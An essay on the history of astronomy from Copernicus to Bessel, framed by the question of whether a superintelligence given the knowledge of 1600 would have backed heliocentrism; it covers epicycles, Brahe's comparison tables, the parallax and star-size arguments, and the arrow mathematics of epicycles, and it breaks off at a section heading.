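# Would a superintelligence have backed heliocentrism or improved the epicycles? Intelligence, consensus and theory choice

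## The question and the astronomy it rests on

Heliocentrism is the view that the Earth and the other planets travel around the Sun. The Polish astronomer Nicolaus Copernicus worked it out mathematically in a book published in 1543. It became the accepted view only in the eighteenth century, after Isaac Newton's physics of 1687 had explained how the Earth could move. For much of the time in between, most astronomers, including many very good ones, thought it false.

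That history has become a test case for thinking about superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. If one had existed while experts wrongly believed that the Sun orbits the Earth, would it have rejected their view or made the accepted astronomy work better?

Suppose someone gives such a system everything that people had written and observed by the end of 1600, and asks it how the heavens are arranged. This material includes Aristotle's physics, ancient astronomy, Copernicus's book and the arguments against it. It also includes the observing records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who measured the sky more accurately than anyone before him. Brahe guarded those records, and the mathematician Terence Tao, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, recalls that he let his own colleague Johannes Kepler see only a little at a time.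 So the system starts out better informed than any astronomer of the day except Brahe. It does not have Newton's physics or any observations made with a telescope, which Galileo first turned on the sky in 1609.

It also starts out facing a consensus, the view that most qualified specialists and teaching institutions accept at a given time. In 1600 the consensus was that the Earth stands still. Probably fewer than a dozen people adopted Copernicus's system between his death and Galileo's work, according to *Cosmological Revolution III*, a set of course notes from Central Connecticut State University.

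Backing heliocentrism and improving the epicycles overlap as options, because Copernicus used epicycles too. By 1600, astronomers also had a third option, which kept the Earth at rest but retained most of the attractive features of Copernicus's system.

### What the naked eye sees

From the ground, the stars look like lights on the inside of a sphere that turns from east to west once every 23 hours and 56 minutes. The Sun drifts slowly eastward against them and returns to its starting place after about 365¼ days. The five planets visible without a telescope usually drift eastward too, but every so often a planet slows, stops, moves westward for a while, and then turns eastward again. This westward motion is called retrograde motion.

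The planets' retrograde (backward) motion follows rules that Timberlake (2013), in *Modeling the History of Astronomy*, has students rediscover with simulated skies. Mercury and Venus are never more than 28 and 48 degrees from the Sun, respectively, and the middle of their retrograde motion comes when they are in line with it. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn can be at any angle to the Sun, but the middle of their retrograde motion always comes when they are opposite it in the sky. All five planets look somewhat brighter at that time, Mars most of all. Any theory of the planets has to reproduce this link between each planet's retrograde motion and its position relative to the Sun.

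### Four arrangements of the heavens

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, placed a motionless Earth near the centre of the universe. In his system, each planet moves on a circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle, the deferent. On the inner part of its epicycle, the planet moves against the motion of the deferent and appears from the Earth to move backwards. It is also closer to the Earth then, and so brighter. Observation gives the relative size of the two circles. For Venus, the ratio of the epicycle's radius to the deferent's is the sine of the planet's greatest angle from the Sun, 48 degrees, or about 0.74. The system needs extra rules to match the timing of the backward motion to the Sun's position. The centres of Mercury's and Venus's epicycles must stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun. For the other three planets, the line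 from the epicycle's centre to the planet must stay parallel to the Earth-Sun line.

Two circles turning evenly do not quite reproduce the planets' motion, which is more uneven. Ptolemy therefore moved the Earth off the deferent's centre and marked another point, the equant, at the same distance from the centre on the opposite side. The epicycle's centre covers equal angles in equal times as seen from the equant, so its speed along the deferent varies and is greatest on the side nearest the Earth.

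Copernicus put the Sun near the centre and made the Earth a planet, which spins once a day and goes round the Sun once a year. In the Copernican system retrograde motion needs no circle of its own. The Earth moves faster on its inner orbit and overtakes Mars, which then seems to move backwards against the stars, as a slower car seems to when you pass it. The timing of retrograde motion relative to the Sun follows without any extra rule. The same 0.74 is now the radius of Venus's orbit as a fraction of the Earth's. A similar calculation works for every planet, so observations determine the planets' order and relative spacing, which Ptolemy's geometry had left open.

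*Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015) explains why Ptolemy's system worked as well as it did. An observer on a moving Earth sees each planet's motion with the Earth's own motion subtracted from it. Subtracting one roughly circular motion from another produces a circle riding on a circle. For Mars, the deferent is Mars's real orbit and the epicycle is the Earth's, while for Venus the roles are reversed.

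Copernicus removed those large epicycles but added small ones. He held to the old principle that heavenly bodies move in circles at constant speeds, and he disliked the equant, so he needed another way to make the planets speed up and slow down. Like Ptolemy, he put circles on circles, as the Library of Congress notes in *Whose Revolution?*. In an early outline of the theory, quoted in the essay *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, he counted seven circles for Mercury, five for Venus, three for the Earth, four for the Moon and five each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, thirty-four in all. Scholars disagree about whether he really dispensed with the equant. The historian Noel Swerdlow held that he neither did so nor wished to, and that the equant was as fundamental to his planetary theory as to Ptolemy's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nicolaus Copernicus* replies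 that Swerdlow confuses intention with result, since Copernicus believed that the equant had to go and gave that as a reason for reforming astronomy. The new circles brought no clear gain in accuracy over Ptolemy's.

Brahe wanted the advantages of Copernicus's arrangement without the moving Earth. In the Tychonic system the Earth stands still, the Moon and the Sun circle the Earth, and the other five planets circle the Sun. The historian Thomas Kuhn, in *The Copernican Revolution*, uses an imaginary clockwork to show how close this is to Copernicus's system. The Earth is fixed to a table, a rigid arm carries the Sun round it, and another arm, attached to the Sun, carries Mars. If you pick up the running mechanism and pin down the Sun instead of the Earth, the distances and angles between the three bodies remain the same at every moment. Only the stars could reveal a difference, because from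 a moving Earth they should shift slightly over the course of a year. This effect is called stellar parallax, and nobody in 1600 could detect it. Kuhn adds that the full Tychonic system needed its own small epicycles and equants.

Kepler, who inherited Brahe's observations, gave up circles. In the Keplerian system, which he published in 1609, each planet moves on an ellipse, a closed oval curve, with the Sun at one of its two foci. (If both ends of a slack string are pinned to a board and a pencil is moved so that it keeps the string taut, it draws an ellipse with the pins as its foci.) A line from the Sun to the planet sweeps over equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. In 1619 Kepler added a law linking the planets: the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. A planet four times as far out as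 the Earth would therefore take eight years to go round. With one curve and one rule for speed, Kepler could do without epicycles, off-centre circles and equants, and his predictions were as accurate as the observations. The 1600 file contains none of this work, but it does contain most of the observations that led him to the ellipse.

### Frameworks, models and refinements

Some differences among these four systems are more basic than others. A framework is the set of core assumptions that a family of models shares, such as "the Earth is at rest". A model is a framework with every number filled in, so that it predicts a planet's position on a given night. Ptolemy's scheme for Mars is a model once it has figures for the two radii, the off-centre distance, the periods and a starting position. A refinement keeps the framework but changes a model's numbers or its auxiliary assumptions, which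 are claims outside the core that predictions also depend on, such as a figure for the distance of the stars. Enlarging Mars's epicycle by one per cent to match a new observation is a refinement.

"Adding epicycles" has become an insult, and refinement has a worse reputation than it deserves. Some of Kepler's best early work refined Copernicus's model without changing its framework. Copernicus had drawn the planes of all the planetary orbits through the centre of the Earth's orbit, a leftover from astronomy that gave the Earth a special role. Kepler redrew them through the Sun. Kuhn writes that this was the first significant progress since Ptolemy in accounting for the way planets wander north and south of the Sun's yearly path.

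It also matters which assumption counts as the core. Most astronomers of 1600 believed both that the Earth rests and that heavenly motions are made up of circles. Copernicus set the Earth moving and kept the circles. Brahe kept both assumptions, but the paths of Mars and the Sun cross in his system, which ruled out the solid crystalline spheres traditionally thought to carry the planets. Kepler moved the Earth and dropped the circles. It was also possible to drop the circles and keep the Earth at rest. By the same argument as Kuhn's clockwork, a system in which the Sun moves around a resting Earth and carries five elliptical orbits with it would match Kepler's predictions of planetary positions exactly. A superintelligence that chose this system would have found the right curves and overturned one ancient assumption, while still agreeing with nearly everyone that the Earth does not move.

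### What "backing" a theory could mean

To "back" a theory can mean conceiving it, giving it a high probability, pursuing it, or championing it. The astronomers show how easily a person can do some of these without the others.

To conceive a theory is to have it as a candidate. With a cut-off of 1600, a system could conceive of heliocentrism by little more than reading, since Copernicus's book is in the file and Aristarchus of Samos had proposed a Sun-centred system in antiquity. But it would have to come up with elliptical orbits itself. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wants a machine that can do this, one that writes "What if everyone is wrong about this?" against all the textbooks. Tao thinks that ideas are no longer scarce, because AI has made generating them almost effortless, and that the difficulty is now in checking them. Kepler conceived plenty of theories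 that failed. One nested the five regular solids (the cube, the tetrahedron and so on) between the planets' spheres to fix their spacing, and by Tao's rough figure it missed Brahe's data by 10 per cent.

Accepting a theory, or giving it a high probability, goes further. Brahe knew Copernican astronomy thoroughly before he designed his own system, but he opposed heliocentrism all his life. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* asks whether its readers would have accepted heliocentrism on the evidence and arguments then available, leaving aside whether they would have had the courage to say so. Even preferring a theory to its rivals doesn't require believing it. Suppose an astronomer in 1600 gave Copernicus's arrangement a 40 per cent chance, Brahe's 35 and Ptolemy's 25. This astronomer would rank heliocentrism first and still think it more likely false than true.

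To pursue a theory is to judge it worth working on, which does not require believing it. Kepler was already a convinced Copernican when he gave much of his time for almost ten years to the orbit of Mars, trying one combination of circles after another and rejecting each when it disagreed with Brahe's data. Brahe, however, put serious effort into testing the Copernican theory, which he never accepted, by looking for stellar parallax with his large new instruments. A theory with one chance in ten of being true can deserve years of work if the test is feasible and the answer matters a great deal.

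Championing a theory means arguing publicly for it when the consensus rejects it. Copernicus believed in his system but held his book back for more than thirty years because, according to the Library of Congress essay, he expected controversy. Kepler opened his first important book, in 1596, with a long defence of Copernicus. Someone can also champion a theory without believing it. Lawyers may argue for positions they don't believe as part of their job, and a machine could argue well that the Earth moves simply because someone asked it to.

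### What the answer depends on

Whether a superintelligence would perform any of these acts depends on what data it has and whether it can order new observations, on what goal someone gave it or trained it for, and on whether it learns from texts or from measurements.

The available data limited what any reasoner could have concluded, however intelligent. Brahe's planetary positions were normally accurate to about 4 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Kepler discarded some circle-based schemes whose errors never exceeded 8 arcminutes. Kuhn remarks that most of the schemes Kepler rejected would have satisfied every earlier mathematical astronomer. A system of compounded circles fits observations less precise than Brahe's, so a reasoner who had only those would have lacked Kepler's grounds for abandoning circles. The observations Copernicus used contained so many errors that,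 in Kuhn's judgement, no planetary theory could have reconciled them.

The power to order new observations, some of them simple, could change this. A system that can only read existing records is limited to what people thought to observe. In the 1570s Brahe and others showed that a new star and a comet lay beyond the Moon, in a region that Aristotle's followers held to be changeless. Michael Maestlin, Kepler's teacher, reached that conclusion about the star using only a piece of thread. Kuhn points out that astronomers could have made such observations at any time since remote antiquity, but either nobody had or nobody had drawn the conclusion. The observations don't bear directly on whether the Earth moves, but they weakened the picture of the heavens that went with a resting Earth.

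A system rewarded for accurate tables of planetary positions has no reason to prefer a stationary Sun to a stationary Earth, since the Copernican and Tychonic arrangements give the same tables. A system that has to describe what the heavens are really like must choose between them on other grounds. Human astronomers also differed in their goals. Copernicus wanted uniform circular motion, while Kepler wanted a physical cause and rejected Brahe's system partly because he believed that the Sun pushed the planets around.

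What the system learns from also matters. Measurements are angles and times taken from the Earth, and they include no claim that it is at rest. Texts contain their writers' opinions as well, and in 1600 nearly all writers believed the Earth was still. An opinion piece on Naked Capitalism, *Could an AI Have Suggested that the Earth Is Not at the Centre ...*, argues that a language model (a program that learns to predict the next words of a text) would strongly favour an Earth-centred universe if most of its sources did. *Galileo Condemned by AI*, from the Vatican Observatory, quotes a thought experiment that places such a model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, and predicts that it would repeat the consensus. Neither piece is based on an experiment with such a model. The 1600 file contains both centuries of commentary on Aristotle and Brahe's measurements, so the outcome depends a good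 deal on how the system's makers have it learn from each.

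## What the evidence showed between Copernicus and Newton

In 1543, Copernicus offered astronomers an explanation of retrograde motion and a definite order and spacing for the planets. But he had no observation that required the Earth to move, and the physics of the day ruled that motion out. Evidence on the question then arrived piecemeal over almost three hundred years, and some of the best of it, judged by what people knew at the time, favoured a stationary Earth.

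### 1543: the falling ball

The oldest objection to a moving Earth concerns falling bodies. In Aristotle's physics, a heavy object stops moving when nothing pushes it. Tao, talking to Patel, gives this belief as one reason the Earth-centred view lasted so long, since if things naturally come to rest, people on a moving Earth ought to fall over. A ball dropped from a 100-metre tower takes about four and a half seconds to reach the ground. If the Earth spins, the ground at the latitude of Bologna moves east at about 330 metres a second. A ball that lost this motion when dropped would land about a kilometre and a half west of the tower, and nobody has ever seen that happen.

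Brahe used the tower argument in his letters to Christoph Rothmann, a German Copernican. He also argued that cannon on a turning Earth should shoot farther in one direction than in the other. Blair (1990) writes in *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* that Brahe invented neither argument and could have read both in the work of his older contemporary Caspar Peucer. Brahe also thought the Earth too "lazy and ignoble" a body to travel.

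The ball shares the tower's motion before it is dropped and keeps that motion while it falls. Galileo argued this at length in his *Dialogue* of 1632, and Newton made it a general law in 1687. A Copernican in 1600 could guess this but had no worked-out physics to replace Aristotle's.

A subtler version of the objection remained after Galileo. The top of a tower is farther from the Earth's axis than the foot, so on a spinning Earth it moves slightly faster, and a ball dropped from it should land a little to the east. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli argued in 1651 that a rotating Earth should deflect falling bodies and projectiles. Since he knew of no such deflection, he concluded that the Earth does not spin. *The Coriolis Effect Apparently Described in Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Arguments* (2010) treats his argument as an early description of what is now called the Coriolis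 effect.

Riccioli was right that the Earth's rotation would deflect a falling ball, but wrong to think that he would have noticed it. For a tower of height h, the top moves faster than the foot by 2πh/T, where T is the time of one rotation, and the fall lasts √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Multiplying the two gives a drift of 3.3 centimetres for 100 metres at the equator. The full calculation, which *Giovanni Battista Riccioli's Seventy-Seven Arguments Against the Motion of the Earth* (2010) also sets out, multiplies this by two-thirds and by the cosine of the latitude. That leaves 2.2 centimetres at the equator and 1.6 at 45 degrees north, close to the latitude of Bologna. Riccioli was a serious experimenter, and *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) mentions a table of twenty-one pairs of balls that he dropped from Bologna's Asinelli tower. But a drift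 of about a centimetre and a half over a hundred metres is easily lost in the scatter of hand-released balls. Giovanni Guglielmini detected the drift at the same tower in the early 1790s, when the Earth's motion was already widely accepted.

### 1600: Brahe's notebooks

People disagree about whether Copernicus's theory predicted the planets' positions better than Ptolemy's, which would have been a reason to believe it. The best evidence comes from Brahe, who often wrote down where each theory placed a planet on the night he observed it. No other extensive record of such comparisons survives from the sixteenth century. An essay in the review Inference collects his entries, which run from 1564 to his death in 1601.

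Brahe took Ptolemy's predictions from the Alfonsine tables, which astronomers in Toledo had computed in the thirteenth century, or from almanacs that relied on them. For Copernicus's predictions he mostly used the Prutenic tables, which Erasmus Reinhold had computed from Copernicus's book and published in 1551. The essay counts how often each prediction came closer to the observed position, separately for longitude (the position along the Sun's yearly path) and latitude (the distance north or south of that path). The Sun has no latitude to compare. The cases missing from each row are ties.

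| | Longitudes compared | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Latitudes compared | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 57 | 38 | 17 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 39 | 22 | 17 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
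| All | 301 | 122 | 172 | 198 | 118 | 76 |

For the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, Copernicus was closer in 116 of 148 cases. For the Sun, Mercury and Venus together, Ptolemy was closer in 84 of 135, but 54 of those 84 were for the Sun, and Copernicus led 31 to 30 for Mercury and Venus. Ptolemy was also closer in 84 of 132 cases for the latitudes of the three outer planets. A simple count of all 499 comparisons gives Copernicus 248 and Ptolemy 240.

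That near-tie understates Copernicus's advantage, because his margins were much larger when he was closer. Ptolemy was closer on Saturn's longitude in sixteen cases, but fifteen of those come from 1600, all by 5 arcminutes or less. When Copernicus was closer on Saturn, the median margin was about two degrees. For Jupiter, the median margin was 1 degree 12 arcminutes when Copernicus was closer and 17 arcminutes when Ptolemy was.

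Neither theory predicted planetary positions accurately, however. On 10 August 1593 the Alfonsine tables put Mars more than five degrees too far along its path, and the Prutenic tables put it more than four degrees too far back, an error about eight times the apparent width of the Moon.

The totals also overstate the evidence, since they probably represent a few dozen independent tests rather than three hundred. Many of the observations fall on neighbouring nights, when a slow planet has hardly moved and a table's error has hardly changed. Nine of the 46 Saturn longitudes date from December 1591 and amount to little more than one test. For Venus, the result depended heavily on the season. Ptolemy was closer in all nine longitude comparisons from April 1589, and Copernicus was closer in all eight from September to November 1591.

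Brahe's comparison was also limited because it tested tables as well as theories. The Alfonsine tables were some three centuries old, and a small error in a planet's average speed grows every year, so the more recent Prutenic tables had an advantage. Brahe's notes on lunar eclipses show how much a prediction could depend on the calculation. In November 1584 the Prutenic prediction for the start of an eclipse was off by 2 minutes and the Alfonsine one by 86, but a prediction credited to Michael Maestlin, who had edited a new edition of the Prutenic tables, was off by 101. Even accurate eclipse predictions could not show that the Earth moves, because the Moon circles the Earth in both theories.

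Ptolemy's defenders could also have improved his numbers. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* calculates that the model would have been substantially more precise if the distances of the Earth and the equant from the deferent's centre had been in the ratio 5 to 3 instead of equal, and suggests that this change might have delayed the model's rejection. So a bad prediction for Mars was evidence first against the particular numbers used, and only then against a stationary Earth.

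The common claim that Copernicus was less accurate than Ptolemy is right for the latitudes of Venus and the outer planets. The notebooks do not support it for longitudes, and for those of Mars and Jupiter they come close to showing the opposite. Patel introduces his 2026 interview with the claim, and Tao says there that Copernicus's theory was simpler but "much less accurate". Tao may have had in mind a simplified Copernican system with one circle per planet, since he describes Copernicus's orbits as perfect circles, and the claim would be right about that system. But the system in Copernicus's book, which people used for prediction, had the extra small circles.

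The claim seems to have grown stronger as people repeated it. In 1957 Kuhn wrote that Reinhold's tables "for most applications, were measurably superior to the old", but that Copernicus's mathematical system was intrinsically no more accurate than Ptolemy's. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he kept only the unfavourable half, writing that before Kepler the Copernican theory "scarcely improved upon the predictions of planetary position made by Ptolemy". The historian Owen Gingerich held in 1973 that there was little way to tell the two sets of tables apart until Brahe's observations. In 1990 the economist Gregory Mankiw wrote, in a parable about macroeconomics, that the Ptolemaic system had been superior. Inference quotes all of these. A milder version still circulates. The philosopher Crupi quotes the physicist Carlo Rovelli as saying that Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory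 before its predictions surpassed Ptolemy's. Kuhn's 1957 verdict, which distinguishes the tables from the system behind them, fits the notebooks best.

The essay in Inference goes too far the other way when it concludes that astronomers had "a good and purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory". Brahe, who made the observations, did not adopt it. In a letter of 1590, which Blair quotes, he wrote that Copernicus's hypothesis matched the heavens more closely than Ptolemy's, even though it missed Mars by three degrees or more at times. He could accept this and still hold that the Earth was at rest, because his own system gives the planets the same apparent motions as Copernicus's. Accurate longitudes were a reason to prefer Copernicus's numbers to the Alfonsine ones, but they did not show whether the Earth moves.

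### The missing parallax and the giant stars

Stellar parallax, the apparent yearly shift of the stars, could in principle settle whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Copernicus held that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. Brahe searched for it repeatedly and did not find it.

Tycho Brahe's instruments could fix a star's position to about one arcminute. A Copernican therefore had to put the stars so far away that the Earth's whole orbit, which is two Earth–Sun distances across, would look no more than one arcminute wide from there. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, calculates this minimum distance as almost 7,000 Earth–Sun distances. Saturn, the farthest planet then known, is only about nine Earth–Sun distances from the Sun, so the void between Saturn and the stars would have to be more than 700 times as deep as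 the whole planetary system.

Brahe thought such a void absurd, but his stronger argument was about the size of the stars. Stars seem to have a width to the naked eye, and Brahe measured it at about two arcminutes for a bright star and about one for a middling star, of the "third magnitude" in the traditional ranking. If the middling star were as far away as Copernicus needed, the Earth's orbit would look at most one arcminute wide from the star. The star looks about one arcminute wide from the Earth, and two things that look equally wide from the same distance are equally wide. So the star would have to be at least as big as the Earth's entire orbit.

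The bright stars come out about twice as large again, more than 400 times as wide as the Sun on Brahe's figures. Even the faintest visible stars would be over 70 times as wide as the Sun. If better instruments still found no parallax, the stars would have to be farther away and larger still. If the Earth is at rest, no parallax is expected, so the stars can lie just beyond Saturn. A bright star would then be a reasonable size, about 80 per cent as wide as the Sun.

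At the end of the seventeenth century, the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens called this Brahe's "principal argument" against Copernicus. *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (2023) proposes that Brahe got the idea from a thousand-year-old discussion of the first chapter of Genesis and the sizes of the heavenly bodies, most likely through Augustine.

Copernicans had no good reply. Rothmann accepted the giant stars and saw nothing absurd in them, because a greater king should have a larger palace and God is infinite. The Dutch Copernican Philips Lansbergen still used the image of God's palace in 1629. An impartial astronomer could not have given this argument much weight, since it would excuse stars of any size.

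At first, the telescope did not weaken the objection that stars would have to be enormous if Copernicus were right. In 1624 Galileo answered Francesco Ingoli, a critic of Copernicus, by pointing out that stars look much smaller through a telescope than Brahe had measured them. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) explains why this answer fails. The telescope also made the search for parallax more sensitive by about the same factor, and astronomers still found none. Riccioli's telescopic star widths were roughly a sixth of Brahe's, but he could also have detected a parallax a sixth as large, so the calculated sizes of the stars were as enormous as before. According to *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), Riccioli analysed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus and considered the star-size argument one of the few decisive ones.

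The measured widths were wrong. Stars are so far away that they are effectively points, but light waves spread as they pass through the opening of a small telescope, so an observer sees a small disc. The Moon moves through about its own width in an hour, so it would take nearly four minutes to cover a star that was really two arcminutes wide, and the star would fade gradually. When the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a star cluster, he noted that each star disappeared suddenly. His observations appeared in print shortly after Riccioli's book of 1651. By the early eighteenth century some astronomers had accepted that the discs were, in Edmond Halley's phrase, an "Optick Fallacy".

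Graney reprints an encyclopaedia article of 1836 which defends Brahe by arguing that only the telescope, invented after his death, could have exposed his mistake about the apparent width of stars. This defence may be too generous, because the Moon sometimes covers a star bright enough to follow with the naked eye. Copernicus saw it cover Aldebaran from Bologna in 1497. Anyone who had checked how quickly the star vanished could have seen that its apparent width was misleading. That would have removed the best astronomical argument against the Earth's motion, though it wouldn't have shown that the Earth moves. A reasoner who could order observations in 1600 could have requested this one.

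No naked-eye observer, however clever, could have found the missing parallax. Perryman (2012), in *The History of Astrometry*, puts the limit of the human eye at about one arcminute and the shift of the nearest stars at about one arcsecond, a sixtieth of that. One arcsecond is the width of a euro coin seen from five kilometres.

### 1610: Venus

In late 1610 Galileo followed Venus through his telescope and found that it has phases like the Moon's. Venus is nearly full when it is distant and looks small, and it narrows to a crescent as it comes closer and looks larger.

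Ptolemy's system cannot produce this sequence of phases. It keeps Venus's epicycle in line with the Sun, and astronomers normally placed the whole epicycle on the near side. Most of Venus's lit half would then always face away from the Earth, so Venus could never look nearly full. If the epicycle were beyond the Sun, Venus would always look nearly full. To show both a full face and a thin crescent, Venus has to pass behind the Sun and in front of it, so it must go round the Sun.

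But Venus goes round the Sun in Brahe's system too. Graney notes that this system is fully compatible with both the phases of Venus and the moons Galileo had found circling Jupiter. *The Copernican Episode* quotes Mark Graubard, who thought that reason had been on the side of Galileo's opponents, as saying that the phases "disproved Ptolemy, but not Brahe". From 1611 an impartial astronomer had excellent grounds for giving up Ptolemy's arrangement, but he could not use the phases to choose between Copernicus and Brahe.

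Brahe had tried to get a similar result from Mars almost thirty years earlier. In Ptolemy's system Mars is always farther from the Earth than the Sun is, but in Copernicus's it comes closer than the Sun when the two are on opposite sides of the sky. A nearer body shifts more against the stars as an observer's position changes between evening and morning, so Brahe compared the shift of Mars with the Sun's. In 1584 he wrote that Mars had the smaller shift and that the Earth therefore did not go round the Sun. In 1588 he wrote of the same observations that Mars had the larger shift, as Copernicus required.

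In the meantime Brahe had designed his own system, in which Mars also comes closer to Earth than the Sun does. Blair concludes that one can't understand his reversal without that change in his commitments. Neither report was useful as a measurement, because Brahe adopted an ancient value of nearly 3 arcminutes for the Sun's shift, which is really under 9 arcseconds, and the real shift of Mars was also too small for his instruments. Astronomers long continued to cite his second result because of his reputation. Both letters are in the 1600 file, and a reader who compared them would have good reason to distrust both.

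### 1627 to 1838: from Kepler's tables to a measured star

Kepler published his Rudolphine Tables in 1627, based on his elliptical orbits and Brahe's observations. They gave Sun-centred astronomy its first clear lead in predictive accuracy. In November 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun, as Kepler had predicted. Practical astronomers now had good reason to calculate with ellipses, but they could still hold that the Earth was at rest and that the Sun carried the planets' elliptical orbits around it.

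Newton made that position very hard to keep. If we only describe the motions, we can treat either the Earth or the Sun as still, but we can't choose freely once we account for forces. In Newton's theory of 1687, two bodies that attract each other both move around a common centre, which lies nearer to the heavier one. The Sun is vastly heavier than the Earth, so the Earth must do almost all the moving. Brahe's system would have required an unknown force that carried the Sun and five planets around a small body once a year. Newton's laws of motion also answered the objection about the falling ball. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Crupi quotes, thought Brahe's theory was clearly the best available until Newton's dynamics appeared.

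Direct evidence of the Earth's motion came in the 1720s, when the English astronomer James Bradley was looking for parallax. He found that stars shift over the year by about 20 arcseconds to either side, but three months out of step with what parallax would produce. He worked out that the Earth's speed caused the shift. An observer on a moving Earth has to tilt a telescope slightly forward to catch a star's light, just as someone walking through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward. The Earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which gives an angle of 20 arcseconds. This effect, called stellar aberration, doesn't depend on a star's distance, so Bradley could show that the Earth moves without detecting parallax, which astronomers had still not found.

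Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel completed the search for stellar parallax in 1838. He chose a faint double star, 61 Cygni, because it drifts quickly across the sky and was therefore probably near. Over a year he took about 100 measurements of its angular distance from each of two dimmer stars. He found a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.020. *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (Reid and Menten, 2020) compares this with the modern value of 0.286. The star's full yearly shift is twice its parallax, and is about a hundred times smaller than the smallest shift Brahe could have detected. The modern value puts 61 Cygni at about 720,000 Earth–Sun distances, a hundred times the distance Brahe had found absurd.

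Even then the measurement was difficult. Bessel's two comparison stars gave him 0.369 and 0.260 arcseconds, a difference Reid and Menten attribute largely to the effect of temperature on his instrument. A year earlier, Wilhelm Struve had announced 0.125 arcseconds for the star Vega. This was almost exactly right, but only because two contradictory sets of measurements happened to average out, and with more data he moved to a figure twice as large. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) points out that Thomas Henderson's value for Alpha Centauri was off by 0.5 arcseconds, though he claimed an error of about 0.1. No one's belief in the Earth's motion depended on these numbers any longer. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* notes that even the Catholic Church had by then taken Copernicus's book off its list of banned works.

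## How epicycles fit the data and what fitting leaves undecided

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's tables could both be wrong about Mars's position by several degrees, but both showed it moving backwards when it was opposite the Sun. They agreed on this because both arrangements add essentially the same motions to get a planet's direction from the Earth.

### One sum, three arrangements

In a simplified Copernican system, every planet moves at constant speed on a circle centred on the Sun. Positions in this system are easiest to write as arrows. The expression exp(iθ) stands for an arrow of length 1 pointing at angle θ, so exp(2πit/T) is an arrow that turns once in T days. A number in front sets the arrow's length. Adding two arrows means putting the tail of the second at the tip of the first.

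Mars is 1.524 Earth–Sun distances from the Sun and goes round in 687 days. The Earth is at distance 1 and takes 365.25 days. If both start on the same side of the Sun, then after t days the arrow from the Sun to Mars is 1.524·exp(2πit/687) and the arrow from the Sun to the Earth is exp(2πit/365.25). An observer on the Earth sees Mars along the difference between them:

1.524·exp(2πit/687) − exp(2πit/365.25)

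The first term describes Mars's deferent, a circle of radius 1.524 around the Earth with a period of 687 days. The second describes its epicycle, a circle of radius 1 with a period of one year, whose centre moves along the deferent. The minus sign only means that the second arrow starts half a turn round.

The backward motion follows from the formula. At the start, Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky and only 0.524 away. The deferent carries it east, but the epicycle carries it west slightly faster, so Mars drifts west by about 0.36 degrees a day. About 390 days later, Mars is beyond the Sun, 2.524 away, and both circles together carry it east at about 0.71 degrees a day.

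Since exp(2πit/365.25) is the arrow from the Sun to the Earth, the second term, which has a minus sign, is the arrow from the Earth to the Sun. So the arrow from the centre of Mars's epicycle to Mars always points in the same direction as the arrow from the Earth to the Sun, which Ptolemy had to add as a separate rule. For Venus the yearly circle is the larger one and becomes the deferent, so the centre of Venus's epicycle always lies in line with the Sun, as Ptolemy also required. Arrows can be added in either order, and if you take the yearly one first, the Sun circles the Earth and Mars circles the Sun, which is Brahe's arrangement.

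Ptolemy's figures closely match the formula. He gave each deferent a radius of 60 and Mars's epicycle a radius of 39.5, a ratio of 0.658. The formula gives 1/1.524, or 0.656. For Jupiter, which is 5.203 Earth–Sun distances from the Sun, he used an epicycle radius of 11.5, a ratio of 0.192, and the formula gives 1/5.203, which is also 0.192.

Directions fix only these ratios. If you double both of Mars's circles, Mars is twice as far away but appears in the same place in the sky, and naked-eye astronomers had no way to measure the distance. Ptolemy could therefore scale each planet's pair of circles separately. If we rescale them so that the yearly circle always has radius 1, Mars's deferent has a radius of 60/39.5, or 1.519, and Jupiter's has a radius of 60/11.5, or 5.217. Both are within half a per cent of the planets' real distances from the Sun, measured in Earth-Sun distances. In the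 fourteen centuries between Ptolemy and Copernicus, anyone who assumed that the yearly circles were all the same size could have calculated the Copernican distances from Ptolemy's book.

The yearly term is the same for every planet because it is the Earth's motion. Kepler drew attention to this in 1596. Boccaletti (2001), in *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse*, quotes the historian J. L. E. Dreyer on two of Kepler's diagrams, which show that an outer planet's epicycle looks exactly as wide from the Earth as the Earth's orbit would look from that planet. This is why Mars's epicycle is so much larger than Saturn's. From Mars the Earth's orbit would reach 41 degrees to either side of the Sun, from Jupiter 11 and from Saturn 6. Ptolemy's circles give the same directions whether or not anyone notices this repetition, so their fit doesn't settle whether the repetition is evidence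 that the Earth moves.

### Enough circles can trace any path

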